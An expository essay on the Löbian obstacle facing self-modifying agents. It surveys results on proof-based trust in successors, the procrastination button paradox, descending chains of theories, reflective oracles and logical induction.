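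The agent could still approve a successor by predicting each of its acts and proving each one good separately, but this helps little when the successor is meant to think of things the agent can't.

Even staying the same is a problem, since it amounts to choosing an identical successor. According to *Vingean Reflection*, most such agents with a strong safety requirement would want to destroy themselves, because they can't prove they will be safe in the future.

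The obstacle also affects whether an agent can rely on its past reasoning. In another puzzle from the same post, an agent that is short of memory proves an important statement and writes it down in a notebook. When it needs the statement a week later, it can conclude from the note that it once proved the statement, but not that the statement is true, for the same reason that it can't trust its successor. It therefore has to do the proof again. The mathematician Nik Weaver suggested letting the agent *act* on "this is provable" as if it were "this is true", without adding the statement to its beliefs. That would make the notebook usable, but according to the post, it doesn't overcome the original obstacle.

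Fallenstein and Soares find the same problem in the *Gödel machine*, Jürgen Schmidhuber's design for a program that rewrites itself whenever it can prove that the rewrite is an improvement. They treat it as a suggester-verifier agent whose fallback is to go on being the same kind of agent. It can't approve a successor that checks proofs in the machine's own theory. It also can't prove that any act is strictly better than its fallback, because it can't rule out that its theory is inconsistent. If the theory were inconsistent, the verifier would accept any suggestion, and the suggester might happen to suggest the best possible policy, which no other act could improve on.

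Partly because of these difficulties, some later work drops the requirement of proof. For example, *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) studies agents that maximise expected utility, although probabilities alone don't guarantee that such agents avoid the paradox.

### An agent that uses ordinary arithmetic

Although one proof fails in ZFC, there may be another proof that a later self will press the button. Whether such a proof exists can be settled for an agent that waits whenever there is one, however long. The argument is easier to follow in ordinary arithmetic than in ZFC.

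Let Lₙ be the statement "some self after day n presses". The self on day n presses exactly when arithmetic does not prove Lₙ, so Lₙ amounts to "for some day k after day n, arithmetic does not prove Lₖ". These statements resemble Yablo's list of sentences, with "unprovable" in place of "untrue" and "some later sentence" in place of "all later sentences".

First, suppose arithmetic is inconsistent. Then it proves every statement, including every Lₙ, so every self waits. This means that if any self presses, arithmetic is consistent. This argument is simple enough to carry out inside arithmetic, which therefore proves "if a later self presses, arithmetic is consistent".

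Next, suppose the self on some day waits. Then arithmetic proves that a later self presses and so, by the previous step, that arithmetic is consistent. Gödel showed that arithmetic can prove its own consistency only if it is inconsistent. So if arithmetic is consistent, every self presses. Arithmetic can prove this too, because Gödel's argument can be carried out within arithmetic.

Within arithmetic, then, "a later self will press" is equivalent to "arithmetic is consistent". Arithmetic is consistent, so it can't prove either statement. No self finds a proof that a later self will press, so every self presses the button.

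*Gödelizing the Yablo Sequence* (Cieśliński and Urbaniak, 2013) proved the underlying result by replacing truth with provability in Yablo's paradox. Each sentence in the resulting list is equivalent to the consistency of the background theory, so all the sentences are equivalent to one another. The same holds for the version with "some later sentence", which is the one that matches the button. *Yablo's Paradox and Arithmetical Incompleteness* (Leach-Krouse, 2011) had found a similar link to consistency for two related lists.

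If arithmetic is consistent, tomorrow's self would press the button, so the agent could safely leave it unpressed today. But the agent may use only what arithmetic proves, and it can't prove within arithmetic that tomorrow's self would press.

No real program could follow this rule exactly, since it can't look through infinitely many proofs and report that it found none. An actual suggester has to stop searching at some point. If today's self can search for longer than tomorrow's, it may be able to finish tomorrow's search, see that it finds no proof, and so prove that tomorrow's self will press. It then waits, and tomorrow's self does press. These limits cause no trouble as long as the theory is sound, because the agent waits only if it has a proof that a later self will press, and anything provable in a sound theory is true.

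### A different theory for every day

An agent can't justify trusting a theory by reasoning within that theory, but it can justify trusting a weaker one. Fallenstein and Soares discuss a sequence of theories based on this. T₀ is ZFC, T₁ is ZFC plus axioms that whatever ZFC proves about numbers is true, T₂ extends T₁ in the same way, and so on. An agent that uses T₇ can approve a successor that uses T₆, which can approve one that uses T₅. After seven rewrites the agent uses ZFC and can't justify another rewrite this way.

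Suppose this agent has the button and moves down one rung each day until it reaches ZFC, where it stays. The self that uses T₁ knows that tomorrow's self will either press the button or have a ZFC proof that a later self will. It trusts ZFC, so it waits. Each higher self waits for the same reason. The ZFC self presses the button because the argument about arithmetic applies equally well to ZFC. This happens on the eighth day, so every self that waited was right. The ladder works like a deadline because it ends at ZFC, which serves as the base case.

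Seven rewrites are not many for an agent that hopes to keep improving, and any longer finite series of theories would also run out. An endless series would avoid this, if each theory Tₙ could fully trust the next one, Tₙ₊₁. Löb's theorem doesn't directly rule this out, because no theory would have to trust itself.

The theorem of Herreshoff, Fallenstein and Armstrong shows that no theory in such a series is sound. The button gives a proof. Let the self on day n use Tₙ, and let it wait exactly when Tₙ proves that some self after day n presses. Now reason inside Tₙ:

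- If tomorrow's self presses, then some self after day n presses.
- If tomorrow's self waits, then Tₙ₊₁ proves that a still later self presses. Tₙ trusts Tₙ₊₁, so a still later self does press.

Either way, Tₙ proves that some self after day n presses the button. The same is true for every n, so every self waits and nobody ever presses it. Each theory therefore proves something false.

In Yudkowsky's formulation, the theories have only *nonstandard models*. A model is a structure in which all the axioms of a theory are true, and a nonstandard model of arithmetic contains additional numbers that are larger than 0, 1, 2 and all the other ordinary ones. The theories may still be consistent. Fallenstein (2013), in *An infinitely descending sequence of sound theories each proving the next consistent*, mentions that Yudkowsky and Herreshoff had already constructed a fully trusting series whose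 theories are consistent but unsound. (As the title indicates, weaker kinds of trust can continue forever between sound theories.)

If a program lists the series, the proof that the self of any given day relies on can be checked in each theory. Each theory therefore proves that nobody presses on day 1, that nobody presses on day 2, and so on for each day separately. It also proves that somebody eventually presses. These results don't contradict each other, because any one proof can rule out only finitely many days, which always leaves room for a later press. In a nonstandard model, the press comes on a "day" after all the ordinary days. An agent that uses such a theory can keep waiting without ever finding a contradiction in its beliefs.

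### What the theorem assumes about the series

The statement "some self after day n presses" refers to every later theory at once. For Tₙ to reason about it, a formula of arithmetic must describe the whole series, and Tₙ must trust the next theory as described by that formula. Trusting a theory that happens to come next isn't enough if Tₙ can't prove that it comes next.

Both conditions hold if a program lists the theories, because Tₙ can prove which one the program lists next. When each program in a chain writes the next, their theories can normally be listed this way, so self-modifying agents aren't exempt from the theorem on these grounds.

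The argument needs trust only in claims that a later self presses the button, which have the form "there is a day such that no number encodes a certain proof". Pakhomov and Walsh (2018), in *Reflection ranks and ordinal analysis*, proved the corresponding result without the button. They call a theory Π₃ sound if all its theorems of the form "for every x there is a y such that for every z ..." are true, where the part after "for every z" can be checked by computation. Trusting statements of this form is equivalent to trusting the claims in the button argument. They showed that no program can list a series of theories in which the first is Π₃ sound and each proves that the next is Π₃ sound.

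Their proof starts by supposing that there is such a series. Removing its first theory leaves a shorter series in which each theory still proves the next one Π₃ sound. The removed theory is Π₃ sound, so adding this true fact about the shorter series to it can't cause a contradiction. The removed theory also proves that the shorter series begins with a Π₃ sound theory, so it is consistent to suppose that the shorter series is another example of what the theorem forbids. A weak theory of arithmetic plus the claim that there is such a series therefore proves its own consistency, and by Gödel's result the claim must be false. The proof works because an endless series is still endless without its first theory, whereas a finite one would get shorter.

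If no program can list the series, the answer depends on how one describes it, as Łełyk and Walsh (2025) showed in *Descending sequences in reflection hierarchies*. One kind of description is a formula that defines the axioms of Tₙ for each n. They constructed a series described this way in which every theory is Π₃ sound and proves that the next one is. Their formula is only slightly too complex for a program to evaluate. A program could always confirm that a statement is *not* an axiom, but it might search forever without confirming that one is.

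The button argument fails for this series because "tomorrow's theory proves it" is now a more complicated statement. A proof counts only if its axioms pass a test that no program can always complete. This makes "some later self presses" more complicated too, so it falls outside the range of statements about which these theories trust each other. If they trusted each other about every statement of arithmetic, the button argument would apply again.

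## An endless chain of theories, each trusting the next

An agent that acts on proofs can hand over to a successor whose theory is one level weaker than its own, but after enough handovers it reaches the weakest level and can't hand over again.

Extending the chain past the finite levels doesn't change this. *On the Hierarchy of Natural Theories* (Walsh, 2021) describes how Alan Turing extended a theory by adding the axiom that it is consistent, then the axiom that the extended theory is consistent, and so on. Solomon Feferman later did the same with the stronger axiom that whatever the theory below proves is true. In both constructions, level ω combines all the finite levels, the next level adds the same kind of axiom about level ω, and so on. An agent at level ω can justify a successor at any finite level, say level one million, but after that it has only a million rewrites left. Starting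 above level ω lets the agent delay choosing that number, but it must choose eventually, because the levels are *ordinals*, and a descending sequence of ordinals always ends.

An agent that wants to keep rewriting itself forever therefore needs a chain with no lowest theory, in which Tₙ, the theory it uses on day n, trusts Tₙ₊₁ for every n. If each theory fully trusts the next, none of them is sound, as the argument about the button showed. A chain with weaker trust can go on forever, but that trust covers fewer kinds of promise.

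### Circles and the obvious chain

The theories can't form a circle. Suppose T₀ proves that T₁ is consistent, and T₁ proves that T₀ is consistent. If T₀ were inconsistent, T₁ could also prove that T₀ is inconsistent, so T₁ would contradict itself. T₀ can prove this implication, and it proves that T₁ is consistent, so it proves its own consistency. By Gödel's result, T₀ is then inconsistent. Łełyk and Walsh point out that the same reasoning excludes longer circles.

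The obvious endless chain fails too. Let each Tₙ be ordinary arithmetic plus axioms stating that whatever Tₙ₊₁ proves is true. Stiennon's *Recursively-Defined Logical Theories Are Well-Defined*, which writes up a result of Will Sawin and Benja Fallenstein, shows that this definition has exactly one solution, even though each theory is defined in terms of the next without end. In that respect it differs from "do what you will do tomorrow", which looks a little like it but allows two patterns.

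The proof starts with two solutions and the assumption that arithmetic proves they match, theory for theory. Every theory in either solution contains arithmetic, so every theory also proves that they match. The two solutions' axioms for day n differ only in which version of Tₙ₊₁ they mention, so under this assumption the axioms are equivalent and the solutions match. Arithmetic can carry out this reasoning, so it proves "if arithmetic proves that the solutions match, they match". By Löb's theorem, arithmetic then proves that they match.

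Unfortunately, every theory in the chain is inconsistent. If Tₙ₊₁ proves "0 = 1", then Tₙ can check the proof, and since Tₙ assumes that whatever Tₙ₊₁ proves is true, it proves "0 = 1" as well. A chain of inconsistent theories is therefore a solution, and there is only one solution.

### A chain that might have an end

Paul Christiano and Fallenstein found a chain that works, which Fallenstein wrote up in 2013. Each Tₙ is ordinary arithmetic plus one axiom:

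*If n does not encode a proof of a contradiction in ZFC, then Tₙ₊₁ is consistent.*

If ZFC is consistent, no number encodes such a proof, and arithmetic can prove this for any particular n by checking that number. So every Tₙ proves that Tₙ₊₁ is consistent. Without the condition, Stiennon's argument would apply and every theory in the chain would be inconsistent. The condition blocks that argument because arithmetic can prove it for each number separately but not for all numbers at once.

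To show that T₀ is consistent, first suppose that ZFC is inconsistent, and let n be the smallest number that encodes a contradiction in ZFC. The axiom of Tₙ then has no effect, so Tₙ is just arithmetic. Tₙ₋₁ is arithmetic plus "Tₙ is consistent", Tₙ₋₂ is arithmetic plus "Tₙ₋₁ is consistent", and so on back to T₀. These theories form an ordinary finite ladder, and ZFC proves that every theory on such a ladder is consistent. ZFC therefore proves "if ZFC is inconsistent, T₀ is consistent".

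Suppose T₀ were inconsistent. The contradiction could be checked in ZFC, so ZFC would prove that T₀ is inconsistent. By the previous result, ZFC would then prove its own consistency, which only an inconsistent theory can do. So if ZFC is consistent, T₀ is too.

T₀ is consistent and proves that T₁ is consistent. If T₁ were inconsistent, T₀ could also prove that, by verifying the contradiction, and would then be inconsistent itself. So T₁ is consistent, and by the same reasoning so is T₂, and so on. Every theory in the chain is also sound, because the only axiom that Tₙ adds to arithmetic is true.

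The chain has no base case, but its theories can't prove that. They leave open the possibility that some enormous number encodes a contradiction in ZFC and that the chain ends there. This possibility is enough for the consistency proof to work.

The agent still loses some proving power with every rewrite. Tₙ proves everything that Tₙ₊₁ proves, and it also proves that Tₙ₊₁ is consistent, which Tₙ₊₁ can't. But every theory in the chain is at least as strong as ordinary arithmetic. Logicians often measure a theory's strength by an ordinal. Fallenstein notes that this ordinal can decrease only finitely many times, so from some day on it stays the same.

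### Goals that the agent can hand down

An agent that knows only that its successor's theory is consistent can still rely on that theory for some goals. Fallenstein's example is "do not destroy the world". Suppose that for any time t, a computation can settle whether the world is intact at t. If Tₙ₊₁ proved the false statement that the world will always be intact, then the world would be gone at some time. This could be proved in arithmetic by running the computation up to that time. Tₙ₊₁ would then prove both that the world is always intact and that it isn't, so it would be inconsistent. An agent using Tₙ can follow this argument, so it can trust Tₙ₊₁ about every statement of the form "at every time, nothing bad has happened".

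The argument fails for "some day, someone will press the button". If nobody ever does, this can't be confirmed on any day, because someone could still press it later. A consistent theory can therefore prove the statement even though it is false. Adding a deadline solves the problem, because a computation can settle whether someone presses the button within, say, a hundred years. The agent can then pass that goal down the chain.

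Fallenstein and Soares show that the chain also works for an agent that cares less and less about later times. Such an agent has to prove that an act is worth at least as much in total as its fallback. Suppose each day can be worth anything from 0 to 1, and the agent multiplies the first day's value by 1/2, the second by 1/4, the third by 1/8, and so on. If the fallback reaches a weighted total of 0.3 in its first week and the act gains nothing in its first two days, the act is worse, because its remaining days can add at most 1/4. In general, if the act is worse, then at some point the fallback has already gained more than the act could reach even with perfect days from then on. The act is at least as good if that point never comes, so the agent has to prove a claim of the same form as "nothing bad ever happens". This requires values and weights that a program can calculate exactly.

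### The agent can't see the whole chain

Gaifman asked whether a program could list an endless series of consistent theories in which each proves the next one consistent. Harvey Friedman, Craig Smoryński and Robert Solovay independently showed that it could. As Łełyk and Walsh state the result, the theories can also be sound, but for any such series, arithmetic can't prove that every theory in it proves the next one consistent.

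The second part follows from Löb's theorem. Suppose arithmetic did prove this about a series. Suppose it also proved that every theory in the series is inconsistent. Each theory contains arithmetic, so each would prove the next one inconsistent. Each also proves the next one consistent, so all of them would be inconsistent. This reasoning can be carried out in arithmetic, so by Löb's theorem arithmetic proves that all the theories are inconsistent. Since arithmetic is sound, all the theories are in fact inconsistent.

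An agent on Fallenstein's chain can therefore justify the next day's theory each day, but its builders can't prove in advance from arithmetic alone that it will always be able to do so. They can prove it if they also assume that ZFC is consistent, which is reasonable but has to be assumed from outside the chain.

According to Walsh, all known endless chains of this kind depend on self-reference or similar tricks. The "natural" theories, those that mathematicians study for their own sake, seem to be ordered by strength with no endless descent. Explaining why is a major open problem, partly because nobody has a precise definition of "natural". An agent that wants to rewrite itself forever this way would probably have to use theories that aren't natural.

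### Stronger kinds of trust

The theories need more than consistency to pass down goals that have no deadline, such as pressing the button. Logicians use a series of stronger conditions called *n-consistency*. In the definitions below, the dots stand for something a computation can check.

- A theory is *1-consistent* if it stays consistent when one adds any true statement of the form "for every x, ...".
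- A theory is *2-consistent* if it stays consistent when one adds any true statement of the form "for every x there is a y such that ...".

Higher numbers allow more alternations of "for every" and "there is". Łełyk and Walsh give an equivalent definition that is more useful for agents. If a 1-consistent theory proves a statement of the form "there is an x such that ...", the statement is true. The same holds for a 2-consistent theory and statements of the form "there is an x such that for every y ...". This makes 2-consistency equivalent to the Π₃ soundness in Pakhomov and Walsh's theorem.

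| Each theory is, and proves the next to be | A goal this covers | Can a program list an endless chain? |
|---|---|---|
| consistent | At every time, the world is intact | Yes |
| 1-consistent | Some day, someone presses the button | Yes |
| 2-consistent | From some day on, nothing goes wrong | No |

A chain of theories can easily require too much trust. In 1988 Albert Visser constructed a series in which each theory proves, for every statement of arithmetic, that the statement is true if the next theory proves it. His construction is much the same as Fallenstein's. Tₙ contains the axioms of trust unless some number up to n encodes a contradiction in ZF, which is ZFC without the axiom of choice. The theories are consistent, but Łełyk and Walsh note that they aren't 1-consistent.

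Every theory in the series proves that ZF is inconsistent. Suppose arithmetic proves that they all do. If some number up to n encodes a contradiction in ZF, then Tₙ can prove this by checking. Otherwise, Tₙ proves that Tₙ₊₁ proves ZF inconsistent, and because Tₙ trusts Tₙ₊₁, it proves ZF inconsistent too. By Löb's theorem, every theory in the series really does prove it. Visser's theories therefore prove that their chain has an end, which Fallenstein's merely can't rule out.

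This argument uses trust in only one statement, "there is a number that encodes a contradiction in ZF", so replacing "consistent" with "1-consistent" in Fallenstein's axiom would cause the same problem. Pakhomov and Walsh therefore built their 1-consistent chain differently. Each theory is a weak form of arithmetic plus an axiom with two parts. The first states that some number p encodes a faulty proof, in a certain fragment of arithmetic, of a false statement of the form "there is an x such that ...". The second states that one can add the axiom of 1-consistency p − n times in a row without losing 1-consistency.

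The first part is false, since the fragment is sound. But these theories stay 1-consistent, just as arithmetic stays consistent when one adds "arithmetic is inconsistent". Each Tₙ can prove that no number up to n encodes a faulty proof, so it proves that p is greater than n and that at least one step is left. That lets it prove the next theory 1-consistent. The chain is in effect a countdown from a number larger than all the ordinary ones, so it never reaches zero.

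### The button and 2-consistency

The button example shows why the same countdown can't work for 2-consistency. If each self can search all proofs, however long, "the self on day x presses" means "for every y, y does not encode a proof in Tₓ that a later self will press". So "some later self presses" has the form "there is an x such that for every y ...", which is the form that 2-consistency covers.

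If each theory proves the next 2-consistent, each trusts the next about the button. When a program lists the series, the argument against fully trusting series applies, so every theory proves the false statement that a later self will press. A 2-consistent theory never proves a false statement of this kind, so none of the theories is 2-consistent. The button argument therefore proves the full theorem of Pakhomov and Walsh.

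Their own proof removes the first theory from the series and applies Gödel's result. It uses 2-consistency on a different statement: "for every x there is a y that encodes a proof, in Tₓ, that Tₓ₊₁ is 2-consistent". This statement is true, so T₀ stays consistent when it is added. Both proofs depend on a statement about all days and all proofs at once, which is too complex for 1-consistency to cover.

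This also explains the second part of the result of Friedman, Smoryński and Solovay. If arithmetic already proves that every theory in the chain proves the next one consistent, then T₀ proves it too. Pakhomov and Walsh's argument then doesn't need to add the statement to T₀, so consistency is enough.

The button has the advantage of identifying a particular false theorem in each theory, but Pakhomov and Walsh's method also applies to theories about sets of numbers as well as numbers. There is no endless chain of these theories, whether or not a program can list it, in which each theory trusts the next about all statements of the form "for every set of numbers, ..." and proves only true statements of that form.

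### Chains that no program can list

The logicians Antonio Montalbán and Shavrukov asked what happens to the theorem about 2-consistency when a program can use an *oracle*, an imaginary device that correctly determines whether any given program ever halts. The answer depends on how one describes the series.

Łełyk and Walsh constructed an endless chain in which a formula picks out the axioms of each theory. It again resembles Fallenstein's chain, except that the warning sign is a false theorem instead of a contradiction. Tₙ contains the axiom that Tₙ₊₁ is 2-consistent unless some proof up to n, in a certain strong theory, leads to a false statement of the form "there is an x such that for every y ...". The description needs an oracle because no program can always tell whether such a statement is false.

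Alternatively, the formula can pick out, for each day, a program that lists that day's axioms. Tₙ then has to prove that whatever program the formula picks out for the next day lists a 2-consistent theory. With this encoding, no endless chain exists if only the halting oracle is allowed, but one does exist with a stronger oracle that can also answer questions about programs that use the halting oracle.

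Łełyk and Walsh consider a third version, in which Tₙ must prove the next day's actual program trustworthy without going through the formula. The halting oracle isn't enough here either, at least if each theory proves that the formula picks out some program for the next day.

In the first encoding, the strong theory never proves a false statement of the relevant kind, so the exception never applies. Each theory is therefore equivalent to a fixed base theory plus the axiom that the next one is 2-consistent, and an ordinary program could list them all in that form. But Tₙ proves only that the next theory *as the formula describes it* is 2-consistent. The theories can't all prove that the formula and the program describe the same theories, since that would give the kind of chain that Pakhomov and Walsh ruled out.

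This makes the chain of little use to a self-modifying agent. Its successor will check proofs against an actual list of axioms, and the agent needs to trust that list. A proof about a formula that happens to describe the same axioms doesn't help unless the agent can also prove that the formula describes them.

### Agents with limited time

Now suppose each self searches only for a number of steps that its program calculates in advance, and presses if it hasn't found a proof by then. We can then compute whether the self on a given day presses. "Some later self presses" therefore has the simpler form "there is an x such that ...", and trusting a successor about it requires only 1-consistency.

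So the agent can use Pakhomov and Walsh's 1-consistent chain. By the same reasoning as before, every Tₙ proves that a later self will press the button. This time the theorem must be true, because a 1-consistent theory proves only true statements of this kind. If the button stays available, selves therefore press it on infinitely many days, and every self that waits is right that a later one will press.

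On every day there is a proof that a later self will press, but some selves press because they run out of time before they find it. Before Tₙ can trust the next theory, it has to rule out faulty proofs up to n. If one of those proofs concludes that a number with some property exists, Tₙ has to find such a number, which can take extraordinarily long. Whatever time limits the program sets, the proofs must exceed them infinitely often, since otherwise every self from some day on would wait and the theorem would be false. A self that runs out of time presses without relying on any later self, so it provides the missing base case.

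Some chains are unsafe even with a time limit. Visser's theories prove false statements of the simpler form too, so an agent that uses them will wait forever if its time limits grow fast enough for each self to find the proof.

The impossibility result still matters for agents with limited time, because some of their goals are of the more complex kind, such as "from some day on, nothing goes wrong". An agent might adopt this goal if it expects some early failures. No chain of 2-consistent theories that a program can list lets every self trust its successor about all such goals. But the theorem doesn't rule out any particular goal of this kind. If the agent can prove that nothing will go wrong after a specific day, such as day 100, it has a goal that even Fallenstein's chain can pass from each self to the next.

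All of this assumes an agent that relies on formal proofs. Fallenstein and Soares admit that this assumption is unrealistic, because logic is a poor tool for reasoning about the physical world. They defend the assumption as a starting point because logic is a natural tool for reasoning about a successor's source code, and they expect self-improving systems to use logic when they need to be very confident about what that code will do.

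## Agents that hold probabilities about their own later choices

People can rarely prove that they will do something tomorrow, but they expect to do it, with more or less confidence, and act on that expectation. Demski and colleagues credit Stuart Armstrong with observing that Löb's theorem doesn't hold for probabilistic reasoning, so an agent might be able to rely on its later selves by giving their acts a high probability. This removes the Löbian obstacle, but such an agent can still leave pressing the button to a later self forever.

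### Belief without proof

Replacing proof with belief changes nothing if belief obeys the same rules as proof. Ahrenbach (2024), in *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents*, lists the conditions under which Löb's theorem holds for an agent's beliefs:

- The agent can consider sentences about its own beliefs, such as "if I believe this sentence, then S".
- If it believes A and believes that A implies B, it believes B.
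- It believes everything that its logic proves.
- Whenever it believes something, it believes that it believes it.

The standard logic of belief includes all of these conditions except the first, which people clearly meet. It also includes an axiom that the agent never believes a contradiction. Given this axiom, "if I believe that 0 = 1, then 0 = 1" is a theorem, because its first half is false. The agent therefore believes it, and by Löb's theorem also believes that 0 = 1, which violates the axiom.

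Ahrenbach's remedy is to drop the last condition on the list, so that an agent can believe something without believing that it does. This blocks the usual proof of Löb's theorem but doesn't make general self-trust possible. Let G be the sentence "I don't believe G", and suppose the logic proves that the agent believes "if I believe S, then S is true" for every S. The agent then believes that if it believed G, G would be true, and so it wouldn't believe G. It concludes that it doesn't believe G, which is G itself, so it believes G. The logic has now proved that the agent believes G, so by the third condition the agent also believes that it believes G, which contradicts its earlier conclusion that it doesn't.

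Ahrenbach's own logics have the same problem with knowledge, because they keep the axiom that whatever an agent knows is true. The argument, with "know" in place of "believe", shows that they are inconsistent if they contain the sentence G.

Probabilities offer a way out because they don't force a choice between believing G and not believing it.

### An oracle that may toss a coin

*Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) describes a hypothetical device that answers questions of the form "Does program M output 1 with probability greater than p?" The program may toss coins and may itself consult the device. The device is a *reflective oracle* if it answers yes when the probability is above p and no when it is below p. When the probability is exactly p, it may answer at random, with any odds.

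The oracle is possible because its answers can be random. Suppose a program queries the oracle about whether its own probability of outputting 1 is above one half, then outputs 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if the answer is no. If the probability were above one half, the oracle would answer yes and the program would always output 0, which is a contradiction, and a probability below one half leads to a contradiction in the same way. So the probability must be exactly one half, and the oracle must answer by tossing a fair coin. Fallenstein and colleagues proved that a single oracle can satisfy the conditions for all such programs at once.

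No program can compute the oracle's answers exactly, but a program can approximate some reflective oracles with guesses that converge on the right answers, although it can never tell how close they are. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) extends this earlier result to programs with more than two possible outputs.

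An agent can use the oracle to choose between two acts without simulating anyone. Suppose act 1 is worth 0.8 and act 0 is worth 0.6, on a scale from 0 to 1. The agent writes a program that outputs 1 with probability 0.6, which is one half plus half the difference between the two values. It then asks the oracle whether the program's probability of outputting 1 is above one half. The answer is yes, so the agent takes act 1. If the acts were equally good, the oracle could give either answer, and the agent would follow that answer.

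Fallenstein and colleagues show that when several such agents meet, they play a *Nash equilibrium*, a combination of strategies in which no player could do better by changing only its own. They also show that for every equilibrium of a game, there is an oracle that leads the agents to play it. So if a problem allows several consistent patterns, the agents' behaviour depends on which oracle they have.

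### The button with an oracle

Suppose again that the agent wants someone to press the button and doesn't care when. Let aₙ be the probability that the self on day n presses, and let bₙ be the probability, according to the oracle, that this self or a later one presses. If bₙ₊₁ is below 1, the self on day n does better by pressing. If bₙ₊₁ is exactly 1, pressing and waiting look equally good, and it may do either. The probabilities also have to fit together from one day to the next:

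bₙ = aₙ + (1 − aₙ)bₙ₊₁

If bₙ₊₁ is below 1, the self on day n presses for certain, so bₙ is 1. If bₙ₊₁ is 1, the equation makes bₙ equal to 1 as well. So bₙ is 1 for every n, and every self is certain that someone will press the button. But then every self is also free to wait. If they all wait, the equation reduces to bₙ = bₙ₊₁, which is true when both are 1.

An oracle that is supposed to report correct probabilities can be wrong about whether anyone presses because the program that checks may never stop. The program would run today's self, then tomorrow's, and so on until one of them pressed. If none ever does, it outputs neither yes nor no. The 2015 definition applies only to programs that are practically certain to stop. In the version that Wyeth and colleagues use, the oracle also covers programs that may run forever, and it can divide the probability that a program never stops among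 the possible outputs. Here it can assign all of that probability to "yes". The oracle's guess takes the place of the missing base case, as an axiom of trust did in the earlier version of the story.

With some oracles, the first self presses the button. The agent's rule just doesn't exclude those with which nobody does.

Requiring less than certainty makes the problem worse. Suppose each self presses if the probability of a later press is below 99%, waits if it is above 99%, and may do either at exactly 99%. By the same reasoning as before, bₙ is never below 0.99. If bₙ₊₁ is above 0.99, the self on day n must wait. If bₙ₊₁ is exactly 0.99, that self may press, but all later values of b are then also 0.99, because b never increases from one day to the next and never falls below 0.99. By the equation, no later self then has any chance of pressing. So at most one self in the endless sequence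 has any chance of pressing the button.

In 2013, Christiano and others proposed a logic that assigns probabilities to statements, including statements about those same probabilities. It fails in a similar way, even though it can express "some later self will press" as a single statement, without building it up day by day. The probabilities have to be consistent only for finitely many statements at a time, so the logic can give probability 0 to a press on each particular day and probability 1 to a press on some day.

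### Making delay costly

One proposed repair is to make acts matter less the later they happen. Suppose the agent gains 1/2 if someone has pressed the button by the end of day 1, another 1/4 if someone has pressed it by the end of day 2, another 1/8 for day 3, and so on. A press on day 1 is worth 1 in total, and a first press on day 2 is worth 1/2.

A program can turn this value into a probability by picking day 1 with probability 1/2, day 2 with probability 1/4, and so on. It then runs the selves up to the day it picked and outputs 1 if any of them pressed. The program is certain to stop, so the oracle has no missing probability to assign and must answer correctly. Today's self presses in either case, because waiting is worth nothing if all the later selves would wait, and half as much as pressing now if tomorrow's self would press.

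The repair also works for more complicated problems. Suppose that late acts matter less and less, and that every self chooses the best act available, given correct forecasts of what later selves would do. Then no other plan is better. If one were better by an amount g, there would be some day after which nothing could make a difference of more than g/2. The agent could follow the better plan until that day, return to its own choices afterwards, and still come out ahead. This mixed plan departs from the agent's own choices on only finitely many days. On the last of those days, the agent's own choice is the best one given what follows, so switching back to it loses nothing. The same is then true of the departure before it, and so on back to the start. The agent's own choices are therefore at least as good as the mixed plan, which contradicts the assumption that a better plan exists.

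This is backward induction again, except that the declining importance of later acts replaces the last day. The drawback is still that the agent has to care less about the distant future.

The other proposal keeps the agent's values the same and relies on the risk that later selves will fail. Suppose that each night there is a 1% chance that something permanently disables the agent. The button is certain to be pressed if the agent presses it now, but the chance is at most 99% if the agent leaves it to tomorrow's self. That chance falls to about 90% after ten days and 37% after a hundred. The agent gains nothing by waiting, so it presses at once.

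The risk also prevents the oracle from giving a positive probability to a press that never comes. If nobody ever pressed, the probabilities would have to satisfy bₙ = 0.99bₙ₊₁. Any positive probability would then eventually grow past 1, as one half would after 69 days, so every bₙ must be 0.

This is mathematically the same as reducing the value of a press by 1% a day, but the agent values a press in a thousand years as much as one today and only thinks it less likely to happen. The repair works only if the agent believes the risk is real. If its builders made its successors perfectly reliable, the agent could again wait forever.

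The failure also has to be permanent. Suppose instead that each attempt to press the button fails 10% of the time, and that the next self can try after a failure. If ten later selves try, the chance that they all fail is one in ten billion, and if they keep trying forever, it is zero. A self therefore loses nothing by waiting, so the pattern in which nobody tries is consistent again.

Mistakes that lead a self to press do help. In some models of imperfect agents, each self is more likely to choose an act the better that act looks, but never chooses any act with certainty. If pressing and waiting look equally good, each self might press with probability one half. The first press then comes on the second day, on average, and the selves are right to be certain that someone will press.

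### Trust in later beliefs

No computer can implement a reflective oracle, but a computer could in principle carry out *logical induction*. In *Logical Induction*, Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016) describe a program that gives a probability to every statement of a formal language and revises these probabilities each day, while a slower process proves theorems. They treat the probabilities as prices in a market. A share in a statement costs 70 cents if the statement's probability is 70%, and it is worth a dollar if the statement is true and nothing if it is false. The program is a *logical inductor* if no trader with a reasonably fast strategy can make unlimited profits from these prices while risking only a limited amount.

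The program can also price sentences about its own later prices. For each day n, consider the sentence "The price of this sentence on day n will be below 50 cents." If that price were often well below 50 cents, a trader could profit by buying these sentences, since they would turn out to be true. If it were often well above 50 cents, the trader could profit by selling them. So as n grows, the price on day n approaches 50 cents, so closely that no fast trader can reliably tell which side it will be on.

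At a minimum, the program shouldn't expect its later beliefs to be wrong in a predictable direction. Garrabrant and colleagues proved that, in the long run, the program's current probability for a statement approximately equals the average it expects its later probability to have. But an agent could meet this condition without trusting its later self. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017) describes a reasoner who gives a statement a probability of 50% and is sure that it will later give it 0% if it is true and 100% if it is false. The expected later probability is 50%, so the reasoner meets the condition even though it is sure that its later belief will be wrong.

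A stronger condition is that if the program learned that its later probability for a statement would be above p, its current probability for that statement would be at least p. The condition is unreasonable in this exact form, as the sentence "my later probability for this sentence will be below p" shows. If the program learned that its later probability for this sentence would be above p, it would know that the sentence was false.

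The *self-trust theorem* avoids this problem by giving each possibility a weight that rises gradually from 0 to 1 as the later probability passes p, instead of using a strict cutoff at p. Garrabrant and colleagues proved that, with these weights, today's probability for the statement is at least about p. The sentence about its own probability is no longer a counterexample, because its later probability ends up so close to p that the weight is almost zero.

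This is a kind of self-trust that Löb's theorem rules out for proof systems. But it holds only in the limit, as the days go on, and the program may take an extremely long time to get close to that limit.

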